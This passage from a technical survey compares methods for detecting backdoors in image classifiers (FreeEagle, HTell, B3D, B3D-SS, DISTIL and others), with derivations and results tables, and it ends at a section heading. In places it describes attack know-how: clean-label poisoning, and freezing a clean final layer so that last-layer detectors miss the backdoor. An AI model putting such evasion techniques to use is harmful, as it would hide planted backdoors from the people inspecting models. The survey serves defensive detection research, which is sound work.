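This fits the explanation above, because a trigger that usually fails does not have to overpower the other features. The inspector still has a problem, since a backdoor that works three times in ten can be very useful to an attacker.

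DF-TND also reached an AUROC of 0.92 on 40 models, half of which had been backdoored with a clean-label attack. In this attack, the poisoned images keep their correct labels, but small changes to their pixels give them internal representations similar to those of another class. For instance, a picture labelled "deer" still looks like a deer, but its internal representation resembles that of a plane.

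The recovered patterns often show the shape of the trigger in backdoored models and look like noise in clean ones. Their colour and position can be wrong, possibly because convolutional layers respond to a shape wherever it appears. Wang and colleagues show these patterns only as pictures and do not report how often adding them to real images changes the model's prediction, so we don't know how faithful they are.

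### FreeEagle searches inside the network

FreeEagle, Fu and colleagues' method, also needs the weights but no clean images. It cuts the network at an intermediate layer, such as the 8th layer of VGG-16, into an early part that turns an image into features and a late part, g, that turns features into class probabilities. A patch and a photo filter look very different, but if both activate a backdoor, g must prioritize the trigger's features over those of the real object. FreeEagle therefore inspects only g and does not search for a trigger in pixels.

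For each class c, gradient descent finds a dummy internal representation h, a made-up set of feature values that minimizes

ℓ(c, g(h)) + 0.005 · ‖h‖₂

The first term is the cross-entropy for class c, and the second keeps the values small. FreeEagle computes two dummies per class, averages them, and records the probabilities that the late part gives to all the other classes. In a backdoored model, the target class tends to get a slightly higher probability than the others, with a difference that can be as small as 0.01 against 0.00001.

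Let v_k be the average probability that class k receives from the dummies of other classes. The anomaly score is

(max v − Q₃) / (Q₃ − Q₁)

where Q₁ and Q₃ are the first and third quartiles of v. Similar classes complicate this. In a clean CIFAR-10 model, the dummy for "dog" raises the probability of "cat", which can produce a high score without any backdoor. A weak backdoor can even lower the score, because "cat" then no longer stands out alone. Fu and colleagues therefore measure how far the score lies, in either direction, from a typical clean value, which they set at 1.0 for colour images and 1.5 for greyscale ones.

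FreeEagle checks every pair of classes, so it can find class-specific backdoors, whose trigger works only on images from certain source classes. It detected 70% to 89% of these, depending on the dataset and trigger, and 97% to 99% of ordinary patch backdoors, with at most 5% false positives. These figures use a threshold tuned for each setting on other clean and backdoored models. With one threshold for all settings, the detection rate fell to 65%.

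### Checking only the last layer

Some detectors examine only the end of the network. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) found in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* that the final-layer weights for the target class often have a clearly different distribution from those for other classes. Two detectors from 2026 build on the idea that a backdoor leaves traces there.

DFBScanner (Yu, Fang et al., 2026, *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*) computes up to 62 statistics for each class from the final layer's weights and biases. It combines them into one score per class and compares the profile of scores with the average profile of clean models. HTell (Yu, Yin et al., 2026, *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*) feeds random numbers into the last part of the network in place of real features. If one class gets an unusually high response, HTell flags it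 as the target. The reasoning is that a backdoor enlarges the region of feature space that belongs to its target class.

In their own tests, DFBScanner detected 97% of 4,320 backdoored models with 4% false positives, and HTell detected 99% of 4,850 with 2% false positives. DFBScanner took about a millisecond per model, and HTell took about 13 milliseconds.

Both methods can inspect a model without images, but they need other models for calibration. DFBScanner used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models, and HTell used 85 clean and 485 backdoored ones. Someone had to train these models on images for the same tasks, which a hospital with a single model and no data cannot do. A platform that hosts many models for one task can instead look for outliers among them. In one such test on CIFAR-10, which used no calibration set, DFBScanner found 17 of 18 backdoored models and flagged none of the 126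 clean ones.

MM-BD comes closer to being data-free in practice. For each class, it starts from random images and uses gradients to find the largest possible margin. It then sets aside the largest of these margins, fits a distribution to the rest, and tests whether the largest is an outlier. It requires no reference models, but in HTell's benchmark it detected only 35% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 19% of the clean ones.

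An attacker who knows about the last-layer checks can evade them by taking the final layer from a clean model and keeping it fixed while training the rest on poisoned data. Against this attack, HTell's detection rate fell to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 5% on GTSRB, while the models lost less than one percentage point of ordinary accuracy. Probing one block earlier brought detection back to about 90%, but an attacker could presumably freeze that block too. Model size may also be a limit, since Reese and colleagues found in TrojAI that weight analysis worked best on smaller models with reference sets available, and much less well on large, complex ones.

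### Working without a recovered trigger

An inspector who has only an anomaly score cannot easily confirm the result, because a high score could also come from a uniform class or imbalanced training data. They also cannot screen incoming images for the trigger. If they recovered the trigger, they could stamp it on a few real images once they had some, and show the vendor that the labels change.

Repair becomes harder too, because DeepInspect's method of retraining the model requires a trigger. Both 2026 papers leave repair to future work. The MM-BD paper offers a repair method that needs no trigger. It caps each neuron's activation at the lowest level that preserves ordinary accuracy, but checking that accuracy requires a small set of clean images.

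## B3D estimates the trigger from confidence scores

Unlike DeepInspect and DF-TND, B3D (black-box backdoor detection) works without the model's weights, but it needs clean images, which they do not. Dong and colleagues kept the Neural Cleanse objective, so for each class B3D searches for the smallest mask and pattern that make the model assign clean images to that class. It estimates the gradient by sending the model images stamped with candidate triggers and reading the probability of every class. In their paper on AEVA, which uses only predicted labels, Guo and colleagues accepted B3D as the only existing black-box detector.

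### From one trigger to a distribution over triggers

An inspector who can only query the model could change one value of the mask or pattern at a time and see whether the loss falls. But for a 32 × 32 colour image, the mask has 1,024 values and the pattern has 3,072, so a single step that tests every value would take about 4,100 evaluations of the loss.

B3D instead improves a random process that generates triggers. The idea comes from *Natural Evolution Strategies* (Wierstra, Schaul and colleagues, 2011). This method draws candidates from a probability distribution, scores each one, and shifts the distribution towards candidates with better scores. It works without any information about how the score depends on the candidate.

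The distribution in B3D has two parts. Each mask pixel is a biased coin (a Bernoulli variable) that comes up 1 with probability g(θ_m) and 0 otherwise, where

g(θ) = ½ · (tanh θ + 1)

squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A pixel with θ_m = 0 is on half the time, and one with θ_m = 1 is on 88% of the time. For each pattern value, B3D draws a number from a normal distribution with mean θ_p and standard deviation σ = 0.1, then passes it through g to get a valid colour.

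Let F(m, p) be the Neural Cleanse loss for a mask m and a pattern p. B3D minimizes the average loss of the triggers that the distribution generates:

J(θ_m, θ_p) = E[F(m, p)]

Using an average also allows a search over masks whose pixels are either on or off. The loss has no slope with respect to such a pixel, because the pixel can't take values between 0 and 1, but the average loss changes smoothly with the probability that the pixel is on. *Bayesian Optimization over Discrete and Mixed Spaces via Probabilistic Reparameterization* (2022) applies the same idea to other problems that mix discrete and continuous choices.

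### The two gradient estimates

The derivation rests on one identity: the gradient of a probability π equals π times the gradient of log π. If the pattern stays fixed and π(m) is the probability of drawing mask m, then

∇J = Σ F(m) · ∇π(m) = Σ π(m) · F(m) · ∇log π(m)

where the sum runs over all possible masks. The right-hand side is the average of F(m) · ∇log π(m) over masks drawn from π, so the inspector can approximate it with a random sample of masks. The model affects only F, which the inspector computes from queries. They know π because they chose it.

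For one pixel that is on with probability g, log π is m · log g + (1 − m) · log(1 − g). Its derivative with respect to g is

(m − g) / (g · (1 − g))

By the chain rule, this has to be multiplied by the slope of g(θ), which is 2g(1 − g). The denominator cancels, leaving 2(m − g). With k sampled masks, the estimate for the pixel is therefore

(1/k) · Σⱼ F(mⱼ) · 2(mⱼ − g(θ_m))

For example, a pixel with θ_m = 0 has a probability g = 0.5 of being on. If four sampled masks set it to 1, 0, 1 and 0, with losses of 0.2, 1.0, 0.4 and 1.2, the gradient estimate is (0.2 − 1.0 + 0.4 − 1.2) / 4 = −0.4, because the factor 2(m − g) is +1 when the pixel is on and −1 when it is off. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises θ_m and makes the pixel more likely to be on. This is the right direction because the loss averaged 0.3 with the pixel on and 1.1 with it off. B3D uses Adam with a learning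 rate of 0.05. Adam's first step is about as large as the learning rate, regardless of the gradient's size, so the probability would rise from 0.5 to about 0.525.

The pattern works similarly. B3D draws standard normal noise ε and tries the pattern g(θ_p + σε). The derivative of the log-density with respect to θ_p is ε/σ, which gives the estimate

(1/(kσ)) · Σⱼ F(g(θ_p + σεⱼ)) · εⱼ

If ε = 1 gives a loss of 0.9 and ε = −1 gives 1.1, the estimate is (0.9 − 1.1) / (2 × 0.1) = −1, which is the slope of the loss between the two points.

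Each formula should also average over the other unknown, but that would multiply the number of queries, so B3D uses a single value instead. It keeps the pattern at g(θ_p) while sampling masks and the mask at g(θ_m) while sampling patterns. Fixing the mask is the cruder shortcut, because a pixel that should be fully overwritten in half the samples is instead overwritten at half strength in all of them. The difference shrinks as the mask probabilities approach 0 or 1.

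### Noise in the estimates

Every sampled mask sets all of its pixels at random, so the same 50 losses provide an estimate for every pixel. This keeps the number of queries low but makes the estimates noisy. Suppose a pixel has no effect on the model, every mask has a loss of 5, and the pixel happens to be on in 27 masks and off in 23. The estimate is 5 × (27 − 23) / 50 = 0.4, as large as the real effect in the example above.

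A common way to reduce this noise is to subtract a baseline, such as the average recent loss, from every loss. In this example, subtracting 5 would correctly reduce the estimate to zero. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) describes this technique but warns that it doesn't always reduce the noise. Another way is to sample the noise in pairs, ε and −ε, as in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), which had already used the Gaussian estimate to fool image classifiers through queries. The published B3D algorithm uses neither. It also estimates the effect of the size penalty by sampling, although the inspector could calculate that part exactly without any queries. A more careful version could probably use fewer samples.

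Still, 50 samples work better than the number of unknowns suggests, because the pattern matters only where the mask is on. Once the mask has shrunk to four pixels, only 12 of the 3,072 pattern values affect the loss. Dong and colleagues found that any sample count k between 20 and 100 gave similar results.

B3D also differs from Wierstra and colleagues' method in using plain gradients. The natural gradient, which gave the original method its name, rescales each step according to how much it changes the distribution. Wierstra and colleagues needed this because they also learned σ, and plain updates become unstable as σ shrinks. B3D keeps σ fixed, so for the pattern the two gradients differ only by a constant factor. For the mask, the natural gradient would divide by 4g(1 − g), which approaches zero as g, the pixel's chance of being on, nears 0 or 1. If a pixel with a 1% chance of being on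 were sampled as on, the plain formula would multiply the loss by about 2 and the natural one by about 50.

### One round of the search

For a given class, B3D repeats four steps:

1. Draw a minibatch of clean images and use it for every loss in this round.
2. Draw k masks from the current probabilities. Stamp each one on the whole minibatch with the current pattern, query the model, and add the loss times 2(m − g(θ_m)) to a running total.
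3. Draw k noise vectors and do the same for the pattern, with the mask fixed at g(θ_m) and the loss multiplied by ε.
4. Divide the totals by k and kσ, and let Adam update θ_m and θ_p.

The weight λ on mask size changes during the search, following the Neural Cleanse code that Wang (2018) published as *visualizer.py*. In that code, λ starts at zero by default, so the search first looks for a working trigger of any size. After ten successive checks with a success rate of at least 99%, the program turns on the size penalty. It then raises λ after ten successes in a row and lowers it after ten failures in a row, which pushes the mask towards the smallest size that still works.

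At the end, the inspector can get a definite trigger by turning on every pixel whose probability is at least 0.5. To compare B3D with Neural Cleanse, however, Dong and colleagues measured the size of the "soft" mask, which is the sum of the probabilities g(θ_m).

### The number of queries

With k = 50, each round needs 100 evaluations of the loss, 50 for the mask and 50 for the pattern. Each evaluation sends a minibatch through the model, and the inspector must repeat the search for every class.

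Dong and colleagues report running the search until convergence but do not give the batch size or the number of rounds, so the totals here are only illustrative. If B3D used a batch size of 32, the default in the Neural Cleanse code, one round would take 3,200 queries. A search of 1,000 rounds would take 3.2 million queries per class, or 32 million for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and about 138 million for the 43 classes of GTSRB. At an assumed price of one dollar per thousand images, inspecting one CIFAR-10 model would cost $32,000. Setting k to 20 would cut both the queries and the cost by 60%.

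An auditor running the model on their own hardware could handle these numbers, but they are a serious obstacle for the customer of a paid API. The vendor might also notice the inspection, since millions of images with odd patches would be easy to recognize. In the threat model that Dong and colleagues describe, the vendor may be the attacker, and could then block the account or answer from a clean copy of the model.

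B3D also depends on detailed scores. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) lists it among the black-box detectors that need class probabilities. An API that returns only the five most likely classes will often leave out the class the inspector is testing. If the API rounds that class's probability to 0.00, the cross-entropy becomes infinite.

### Tests on 572 models

Dong and colleagues tested B3D on three datasets, using a ResNet-18 network for all of them:

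- On CIFAR-10, they trained 50 clean models and 150 backdoored ones. The triggers were squares of 1 × 1, 2 × 2 or 3 × 3 pixels with random colours and positions, and 10% of the training images carried one.
- On GTSRB, they trained 43 clean models and 129 backdoored ones, with one model per class for each of the same three sizes.
- On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they trained 50 clean models and 150 backdoored ones, using three fixed patterns of 15 × 15 pixels on images of 224 × 224.

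B3D judged 97.5% of the CIFAR-10 models correctly, 100% of the GTSRB models and 96% of the ImageNet models. On the same models, Neural Cleanse scored 95%, 100% and 96%. TABOR, a later gradient-based method that adds further penalties to Neural Cleanse's objective, scored 95.5%, 100% and 95%.

B3D's 2.5-point lead over Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 amounts to five models out of 200 and comes entirely from clean models. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged eight of the 50 clean models and B3D flagged two, but B3D missed three backdoored models and Neural Cleanse missed two. On ImageNet, each method made eight mistakes. All of B3D's were missed backdoors, and seven of those had the same trigger pattern. Both methods recovered their largest masks for this pattern, so it stood out least from the uninfected classes.

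These results are good evidence that estimated gradients can replace exact ones when the inspector has enough queries and clean images. However, all the main triggers were small patches, which favors B3D because it searches for small masks.

All three methods used the same outlier test, the MAD rule plus the quarter-of-the-median rule. The second rule can catch a backdoor that the first one misses. Take a made-up ten-class model with these mask norms:

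2.3, 15, 20, 25, 30, 34, 40, 45, 52, 60

The smallest mask is clearly suspicious, but the others vary so much that its anomaly index is only 1.6, below the cutoff of 2. The median is 32, so the second rule flags any mask under 8, including this one. Dong and colleagues do not report how many detections depended on this rule.

### Four outcomes behind one accuracy figure

Dong and colleagues sort the results into four cases:

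- Case I: the method flags a backdoored model and names only the true target class.
- Case II: it names the true target and at least one uninfected class.
- Case III: it flags a clean model, or it flags a backdoored model but names only uninfected classes.
- Case IV: it flags nothing, which is correct for a clean model and a miss for a backdoored one.

The reported accuracy counts Case II as a success, which matters most for the GTSRB models with single-pixel triggers. B3D flagged only the true target in 10 of the 43 models, and Neural Cleanse did so in 14. In the rest, both methods flagged the true target and at least one other class. With 3 × 3 triggers, B3D flagged only the true target in 34 models and Neural Cleanse in 39.

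The next table compares the reported accuracy with a stricter measure that counts a backdoored model as correct only in Case I. The last row is from another CIFAR-10 test with a different network, VGG-16.

| Models | Neural Cleanse, reported | B3D, reported | Neural Cleanse, strict | B3D, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95% | 97.5% | 89% | 89% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 100% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
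| ImageNet subset, ResNet-18 | 96% | 96% | 95.5% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 98.5% | 97% | 90% | 81% |

On the strict count, B3D no longer leads on CIFAR-10, where it and Neural Cleanse each judge 178 of the 200 models correctly, and it does worse than Neural Cleanse on GTSRB and VGG-16. The reported VGG-16 figures are even more generous, since they add up only if a backdoored model counts as correctly judged when the method names only wrong classes. This happened with four models for B3D and three for Neural Cleanse.

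The detector may be right to flag some of the extra classes. Dong and colleagues found that, in a CIFAR-10 model whose planted target was class 0, a very small trigger also worked for class 9. They conclude that poisoning can disturb classes the attacker never chose. A model that has learned to react strongly to one odd pixel might well predict another class in response to a differently coloured pixel.

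### Larger masks and fewer false alarms

B3D recovers larger masks than Neural Cleanse. The table gives the average mask norm for the true target class:

| Dataset and trigger | Pixels in the real trigger | Neural Cleanse | B3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10, 2 × 2 | 4 | 1.51 | 2.31 |
| CIFAR-10, 3 × 3 | 9 | 2.26 | 3.52 |
| ImageNet, first pattern | 225 | 62.1 | 86.1 |
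| ImageNet, second pattern | 225 | 20.6 | 23.5 |
| ImageNet, third pattern | 225 | 38.7 | 56.6 |

One reason is that exact gradients let Neural Cleanse minimize the loss more thoroughly. Another is that it can use faint masks, which only partly overwrite pixels. Overwriting ten pixels at a tenth of full strength adds the same penalty for mask size as overwriting one pixel completely, and sometimes the faint mask works better.

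B3D's averaging discourages faint masks. With everything else fixed, the average loss is a straight-line function of the probability that a pixel is on. In the earlier example, it falls from 1.1 at probability 0 to 0.3 at probability 1, so no probability in between gives a lower loss than both ends. The search therefore tends to push every pixel towards fully on or fully off, like the pixels in a real patch.

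Dong and colleagues use this to explain why B3D raised fewer false alarms on clean CIFAR-10 models. In one clean model, Neural Cleanse found a faint mask for class 1 that covered a large area but had a norm of 20.5, compared with a median of about 35.6 across all classes. This gave class 1 an anomaly index of about 4.3, so the test flagged it even though the mask looked nothing like a planted patch.

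The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. If the two methods were equally prone to false alarms and their results were independent, a gap of eight to two or wider would arise about 9% of the time. With VGG-16, each method flagged one clean model in 50, and on GTSRB neither flagged any. Dong and colleagues did not test a version of Neural Cleanse restricted to on/off masks, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the mask and how much from the noisier search, which may fail to find the unusual faint solutions.

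All of the recovered masks in the table are smaller than the real triggers, because part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor. They can also be in the wrong place. Dong and colleagues tested single-pixel triggers in five models at every position in the image, and the triggers worked at many of them. On ImageNet, the recovered patterns did not resemble the originals, yet they had average success rates of about 99%. Hwang and Seok use the term "functional recovery" when any trigger that works often enough counts as a success. B3D does well by that standard, but its output is poor evidence of what the attacker's trigger looks like.

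### Other attacks and training conditions

Dong and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with two other attacks, training 50 backdoored models for each. The first attack blends a 3 × 3 trigger into the image at 20% strength instead of overwriting the pixels. B3D detected all 50 models, although in 14 of them it also flagged uninfected classes. The second is a clean-label attack that alters the poisoned images so that their real content is hard to learn and the model relies on the trigger instead. B3D and Neural Cleanse each detected 47 of these 50 models.

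The blended test says little about triggers that cover a whole image, since this one was still only nine pixels.

The remaining tests used very few models. Most image classifiers train on randomly flipped and shifted copies of their images, but the main experiments left this step out. B3D found the backdoor in all three models trained with it, one for each trigger size. It also found both backdoors in a model with two target classes. In another model, two triggers led to the same class. B3D flagged the class but recovered only one of the triggers, because its search returns one mask and pattern per class. An inspector who patched the model against the recovered trigger could leave the other one working.

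### Rejecting triggered inputs

A customer who finds a backdoor in a model they can only query has no way to retrain it. Dong and colleagues suggest using the recovered trigger to screen incoming images. For each image x, the customer queries the model twice, once with x and once with x after stamping it with the recovered trigger, and computes

S(x) = D_KL(f(x) ‖ f(stamped x))

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one list of probabilities differs from another. Stamping a clean picture of a dog changes the prediction from "dog" to the target class, so S is large. If the image already carries the attacker's trigger, the model predicts the target class with and without the stamp, so S is close to zero. The customer rejects images with a low S.

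In this test, AUROC is the probability that a random clean image has a higher S than a random triggered one. AUROC was 0.996 on CIFAR-10, 0.995 on GTSRB and 0.981 on ImageNet with triggers from B3D, almost the same as with triggers from Neural Cleanse. STRIP, an earlier filter that does not use a recovered trigger, scored 0.933, 0.494 and 0.713. The recovered trigger can work without looking like the attacker's, because it only has to lead to the same class.

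The filter is weak on clean images that belong to the target class. If the target is "stop", a genuine stop sign gets the same prediction before and after stamping, so its S is low too. On CIFAR-10, a tenth of clean images belong to the target class, so if the filter could not distinguish them from triggered images at all, its AUROC could not exceed 0.95. The reported AUROC is 0.996, so either those images still had slightly higher values of S than triggered images or Dong and colleagues left them out. They do not say which. In the first case, the customer would have to set the cutoff very precisely to avoid rejecting real stop signs.

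## B3D-SS replaces clean images with synthesized ones

B3D works without the model's weights but still needs clean images. Dong and colleagues remove that requirement in a variant called B3D-SS, for "synthetic samples". The inspector creates artificial images by querying the model, then runs the same B3D search on them.

Like DeepInspect's reconstructed images, these don't have to show anything a person would recognize, but not every set of images will do.

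### What the substitute images must do

For the search to recover the attacker's trigger, the trigger has to change the model's predictions on the substitute images to the target class, as it does on real ones. If a white square makes the model classify every photograph as a "stop" sign but does so for only half of the substitutes, it no longer solves the search problem. The search will then return a larger mask or a different pattern.

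At the same time, few other small changes should flip them. Suppose the model gives an image a 35% probability of being a dog and 33% of being a cat. Almost any small change will make the model classify it as a cat, so a set of such images would produce small masks even for classes without a backdoor. These two requirements conflict, because an image that the model classifies as a dog with 99.9% confidence is hard to flip with a false trigger but may also be hard to flip with the real one.

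The model's predictions must also be spread over all the classes. Random noise images look much alike, so a model could easily put most of them in one class. Suppose it assigns 950 of 1,000 random images to class c. The search needs 990 of the stamped images (99%) in class c, so it has to flip only 40 more. A tiny mask will do that even in a clean model, and the outlier test will then probably flag c. In a balanced set with ten classes, 100 images start in class c and the search has to flip another 890.

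### Pushing random images towards each class

To balance the set, the inspector draws random images for each class c and changes their pixels until the model assigns them to c. DeepInspect does much the same using gradients. B3D-SS estimates the gradient from queries, with the update

x ← x − η · (1/(kσ)) · Σⱼ ℓ(c, f(x + δⱼ)) · δⱼ

where η is the step size, ℓ is again the cross-entropy, and the δⱼ are k random noise patterns as large as the image. This is B3D's method for the trigger pattern, applied to the image itself.

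As printed, the formula applies noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pixels that range from 0 to 1, which would obscure the image. The B3D search multiplies the same noise by σ = 0.1. Since this formula also divides by σ, the missing factor is probably a mistake.

For CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, Dong and colleagues started from uniform random noise and made 100 images per class, or 1,000 and 4,300 in total. They found a set of this size sufficient and did not try larger ones. They do not report the number of update steps, but if each image took 100 steps with 50 queries per step, the CIFAR-10 set would need 5 million queries and the GTSRB set 21.5 million. That is fewer than the search itself would need under the assumptions used for B3D, but the inspector has to repeat the synthesis for every model, because another model may classify the same noise differently.

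Images pushed towards the target class may pick up the trigger. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) gives an example with a model that labels fruit and vegetables as "horse". The paper's inversion algorithm favours realistic images that differ from clean ones, and for the horse class it produced pictures that looked like fruit. This could even help B3D-SS. When it searches for a trigger for an uninfected class, it has to move these images away from the target class despite their trigger-like pixels. That should require a larger mask, which makes the target class's small mask stand out more.

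### The same search on different images

B3D-SS and B3D ran on the same models with the same search and outlier test. B3D used clean images instead of synthesized ones, with ten times as many as B3D-SS on CIFAR-10 and half as many on ImageNet. In the strict columns, a backdoored model again counts as detected only if the method flags the true target and no other class.

| Models | B3D, reported | B3D-SS, reported | B3D, strict | B3D-SS, strict |
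|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 89% | 88% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 100% | 100% | 66% | 66% |
| ImageNet subset, ResNet-18 | 96% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 97% | 97.5% | 81% | 68.5% |

Using synthetic images barely reduces the reported accuracy. B3D-SS trails B3D by half a point on ImageNet, or one model out of 200, and scores higher on VGG-16. The strict count reverses the VGG-16 result. B3D-SS flagged uninfected classes alongside the true target in 52 of the 150 backdoored VGG-16 models, compared with 28 for B3D, and named only wrong classes in another six. The reported accuracy counts both kinds of error as successes.

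The recovered triggers also changed. The next table gives the average mask norm for the true target class on CIFAR-10.

| Real trigger | ResNet-18, B3D | ResNet-18, B3D-SS | VGG-16, B3D | VGG-16, B3D-SS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 0.82 | 3.73 | 1.09 | 9.25 |
| 2 × 2 | 2.31 | 2.87 | 2.73 | 6.84 |
| 3 × 3 | 3.52 | 3.86 | 3.84 | 5.91 |

The recovered mask grows most for the single-pixel trigger. The attacker's pixel is a mask of norm 1, and on ResNet-18 it flips the prediction on 99.75% of real images. If it worked as reliably on the synthetic images, the search should have found a mask close to that size, as it did on clean images. So the real trigger probably fails on many of the synthetic ones. This may be because one odd pixel stands out in a photograph, where neighbouring pixels have similar colours, but not in random noise, where every pixel differs sharply from its neighbours. The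 mask sizes are averages over 50 models, though, so a few failed searches with very large masks could account for much of the increase.

Detection still works because uninfected classes need far larger masks. In the one clean ResNet-18 model for which Dong and colleagues publish all the mask norms, none is below 20. The median is about 40, so their rule, which flags any class whose mask norm is below a quarter of the median, would flag anything under 10. The VGG-16 average of 9.25 for single-pixel triggers is only just below that threshold, although masks for the other classes may also be larger on VGG-16.

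B3D-SS did better than B3D on the clean-label attack, detecting all 50 models while B3D missed three. Its triggers were also nearly as good as B3D's for rejecting triggered inputs, with an AUROC of 0.986 on CIFAR-10 and 0.992 on GTSRB. This is good evidence that a pattern found on noise also works on real photographs.

Synthetic images may even be better than clean ones at ruling out false triggers. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) describes a detector that checks whether a perturbation that changes one image's predicted class also works on other images. Two images synthesized separately for the same class are likely to share fewer features than two typical photographs, so a perturbation that exploits the features of one should rarely work on the other. A real trigger doesn't depend on those features. In a test on MNIST with synthesized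 images, one target class escaped detection and another was close to the threshold, but overall the scores separated target classes from other classes better than with real digits.

B3D-SS's false alarms and its results on VGG-16 point to the opposite conclusion. Across the four sets of models in the first table, B3D-SS wrongly flagged seven of 193 clean models, while B3D wrongly flagged three. That difference is small, but the much larger number of extra classes on VGG-16 suggests that noise images often do allow false triggers.

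### BigGAN images on ImageNet

Random noise worked poorly on ImageNet. Dong and colleagues blame the size of the images, which have 49 times as many pixel values as those in CIFAR-10. They instead used 1,000 images from BigGAN, a neural network that generates realistic photographs.

With these images, B3D-SS wrongly flagged one clean model and missed eight backdoored ones. All eight used the trigger pattern on which B3D also performed worst. For another pattern, B3D-SS identified only the true target in 44 of 50 models, compared with all 50 for B3D. In the other six, it flagged both the true target and at least one uninfected class.

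Dong and colleagues do not say what data their BigGAN was trained on, so it is unclear whether this test was free of clean data. In describing the method, they mention generative models "based on different datasets", which would fit an inspector who has no images from the task. But BigGAN is usually trained on ImageNet itself. A generator trained on ImageNet has been trained on real photographs of the ten classes in the test, and its pictures are close substitutes for clean images. If they used such a generator, the experiment is evidence that B3D works with good imitations of clean data, but it is little evidence that B3D would work for an inspector who has no clean data.

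*Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, classifies both synthetic datasets and web collections as out-of-distribution data, meaning images that may differ considerably from the training set. That label would poorly describe images from a BigGAN trained on ImageNet.

The question hardly matters in practice for everyday objects, since anyone can download photographs of dogs. It matters for a hospital whose vendor trained a model on private scans, because there may be no public generator for that kind of image. The hospital would then have only noise to use, which did not work at this size in the ImageNet experiment.

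### Unrelated photographs and diffusion models

More recent methods use other substitutes for clean images. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) presents TRODO, which can use public photographs unrelated to the model's task. It distorts them heavily, then uses gradients to find small changes that raise the model's highest class probability. If the probability rises unusually far, TRODO flags the model. It does not recover a mask and pattern. On models trained on five datasets and infected with eight kinds of attack, each with a single target class, its average accuracy fell from 90.7% with distorted versions of a few clean images to 79.4% with unrelated photographs. Neural Cleanse scored 55.0%, compared with 50% for guessing.

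The choice of unrelated images made a large difference:

- For CIFAR-10 models, accuracy was 96.8% with STL-10, a set of photographs of similar animals and vehicles, and 78.7% with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing.
- For models of handwritten digits, it was 70.9% with STL-10 and 94.6% with Fashion-MNIST.

The pattern is more informative than the exact percentages, because this comparison's figures for the default photographs are identical to those reported for the version with clean images.

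*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) runs trigger inversion on out-of-distribution images. It checks prompt-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Prompt tuning adapts CLIP to a new task by adjusting the text input, without changing the model's weights.

DISTIL, published later in 2025 by Mirzaei and colleagues, generates the trigger instead of the images it is stamped on. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture through a series of small denoising steps. At each of 50 steps, DISTIL uses the inspected model's gradients to steer the picture towards a candidate target class and away from a source class. It also adds random noise at every step to break up fragile adversarial patterns. It scores the finished pattern by adding it to real images from the source class and measuring how much more probable the target class becomes than the source class.

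That last step means DISTIL is data-free only while it generates the trigger. It averaged 81.5% accuracy over six rounds of TrojAI, and 83.7% when it also used clean images during generation. Searching directly over pixel values gave only 65.9%, even with clean images, so the diffusion model contributed far more than the clean data. DISTIL's accuracy fell to 75.9% when it used fixed settings instead of settings tuned on other TrojAI models. An inspector with a single model would not have those tuned settings.

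DISTIL is also slow when there are many classes, because it tests every pair of source and target classes. Mirzaei and colleagues report an average of 14.4 hours per model in the last of the six rounds, where models had up to 130 classes. A faster version tests only one source class for each target and takes about 12 minutes. Average accuracy dropped to 77.5% with this version in their comparison, although they write that it does not sacrifice accuracy.

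An inspector who can find even one real image may not need synthesized ones. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) recovers triggers from a single image. Its method, SmoothInv, averages the model's predictions over many noisy copies of the image, so a change tuned to the image's exact pixels tends to stop working while a robust trigger still works. SmoothInv is designed for patch triggers, and it averaged 68% in the same six TrojAI rounds.

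TRODO, DISTIL and SmoothInv all use gradients, so a customer with only an API could not run them as published. But the customer could borrow the idea of using unrelated photographs and apply it to B3D-SS. They could send 20,000 public pictures to a ten-class model and keep 100 that it assigns to each class. This would produce a balanced set with 20,000 queries instead of 5 million. If the model assigned too few pictures to a class, the customer could use the estimated gradient to push others towards it. Dong and colleagues left other sources of images to future work, so we don't know how well this approach would detect backdoors. The TRODO results suggest choosing pictures that resemble the model's task as closely as possible.

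## AEVA works from predicted labels alone

B3D needs the probability of every class, but some models, especially those built into devices, return only the predicted class. Guo and colleagues designed AEVA (adversarial extreme value analysis) for this hard-label setting. It uses 40 clean images per class.

AEVA computes a separate adversarial perturbation for each clean image, rather than searching for a single trigger that works on all images. Each perturbation is a small change that makes the model assign the image to the class being tested. AEVA then checks whether these changes are concentrated on a few pixels. If the class is the target of a backdoor, those pixels should be the ones the trigger covers.

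### Why labels give no slope

B3D's gradient estimate depends on small differences in the loss, which an inspector who sees only labels cannot observe. Such an inspector can measure only the attack success rate. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeBackdoor* that a small improvement in a trigger is unlikely to flip any example's label, so the success rate usually does not change.

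Labels carry information near a decision boundary, where a tiny change to an image can flip the predicted class. To use this in the Neural Cleanse search, the inspector would need a trigger that brings all the stamped images near the boundary at once. Guo and colleagues consider this too hard with labels alone. A change that brings a photograph of a truck to the edge of "plane" may leave a photograph of a frog far from it. AEVA uses a separate perturbation for each image, so it can bring each one to the boundary individually.

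### Estimating a gradient at the boundary

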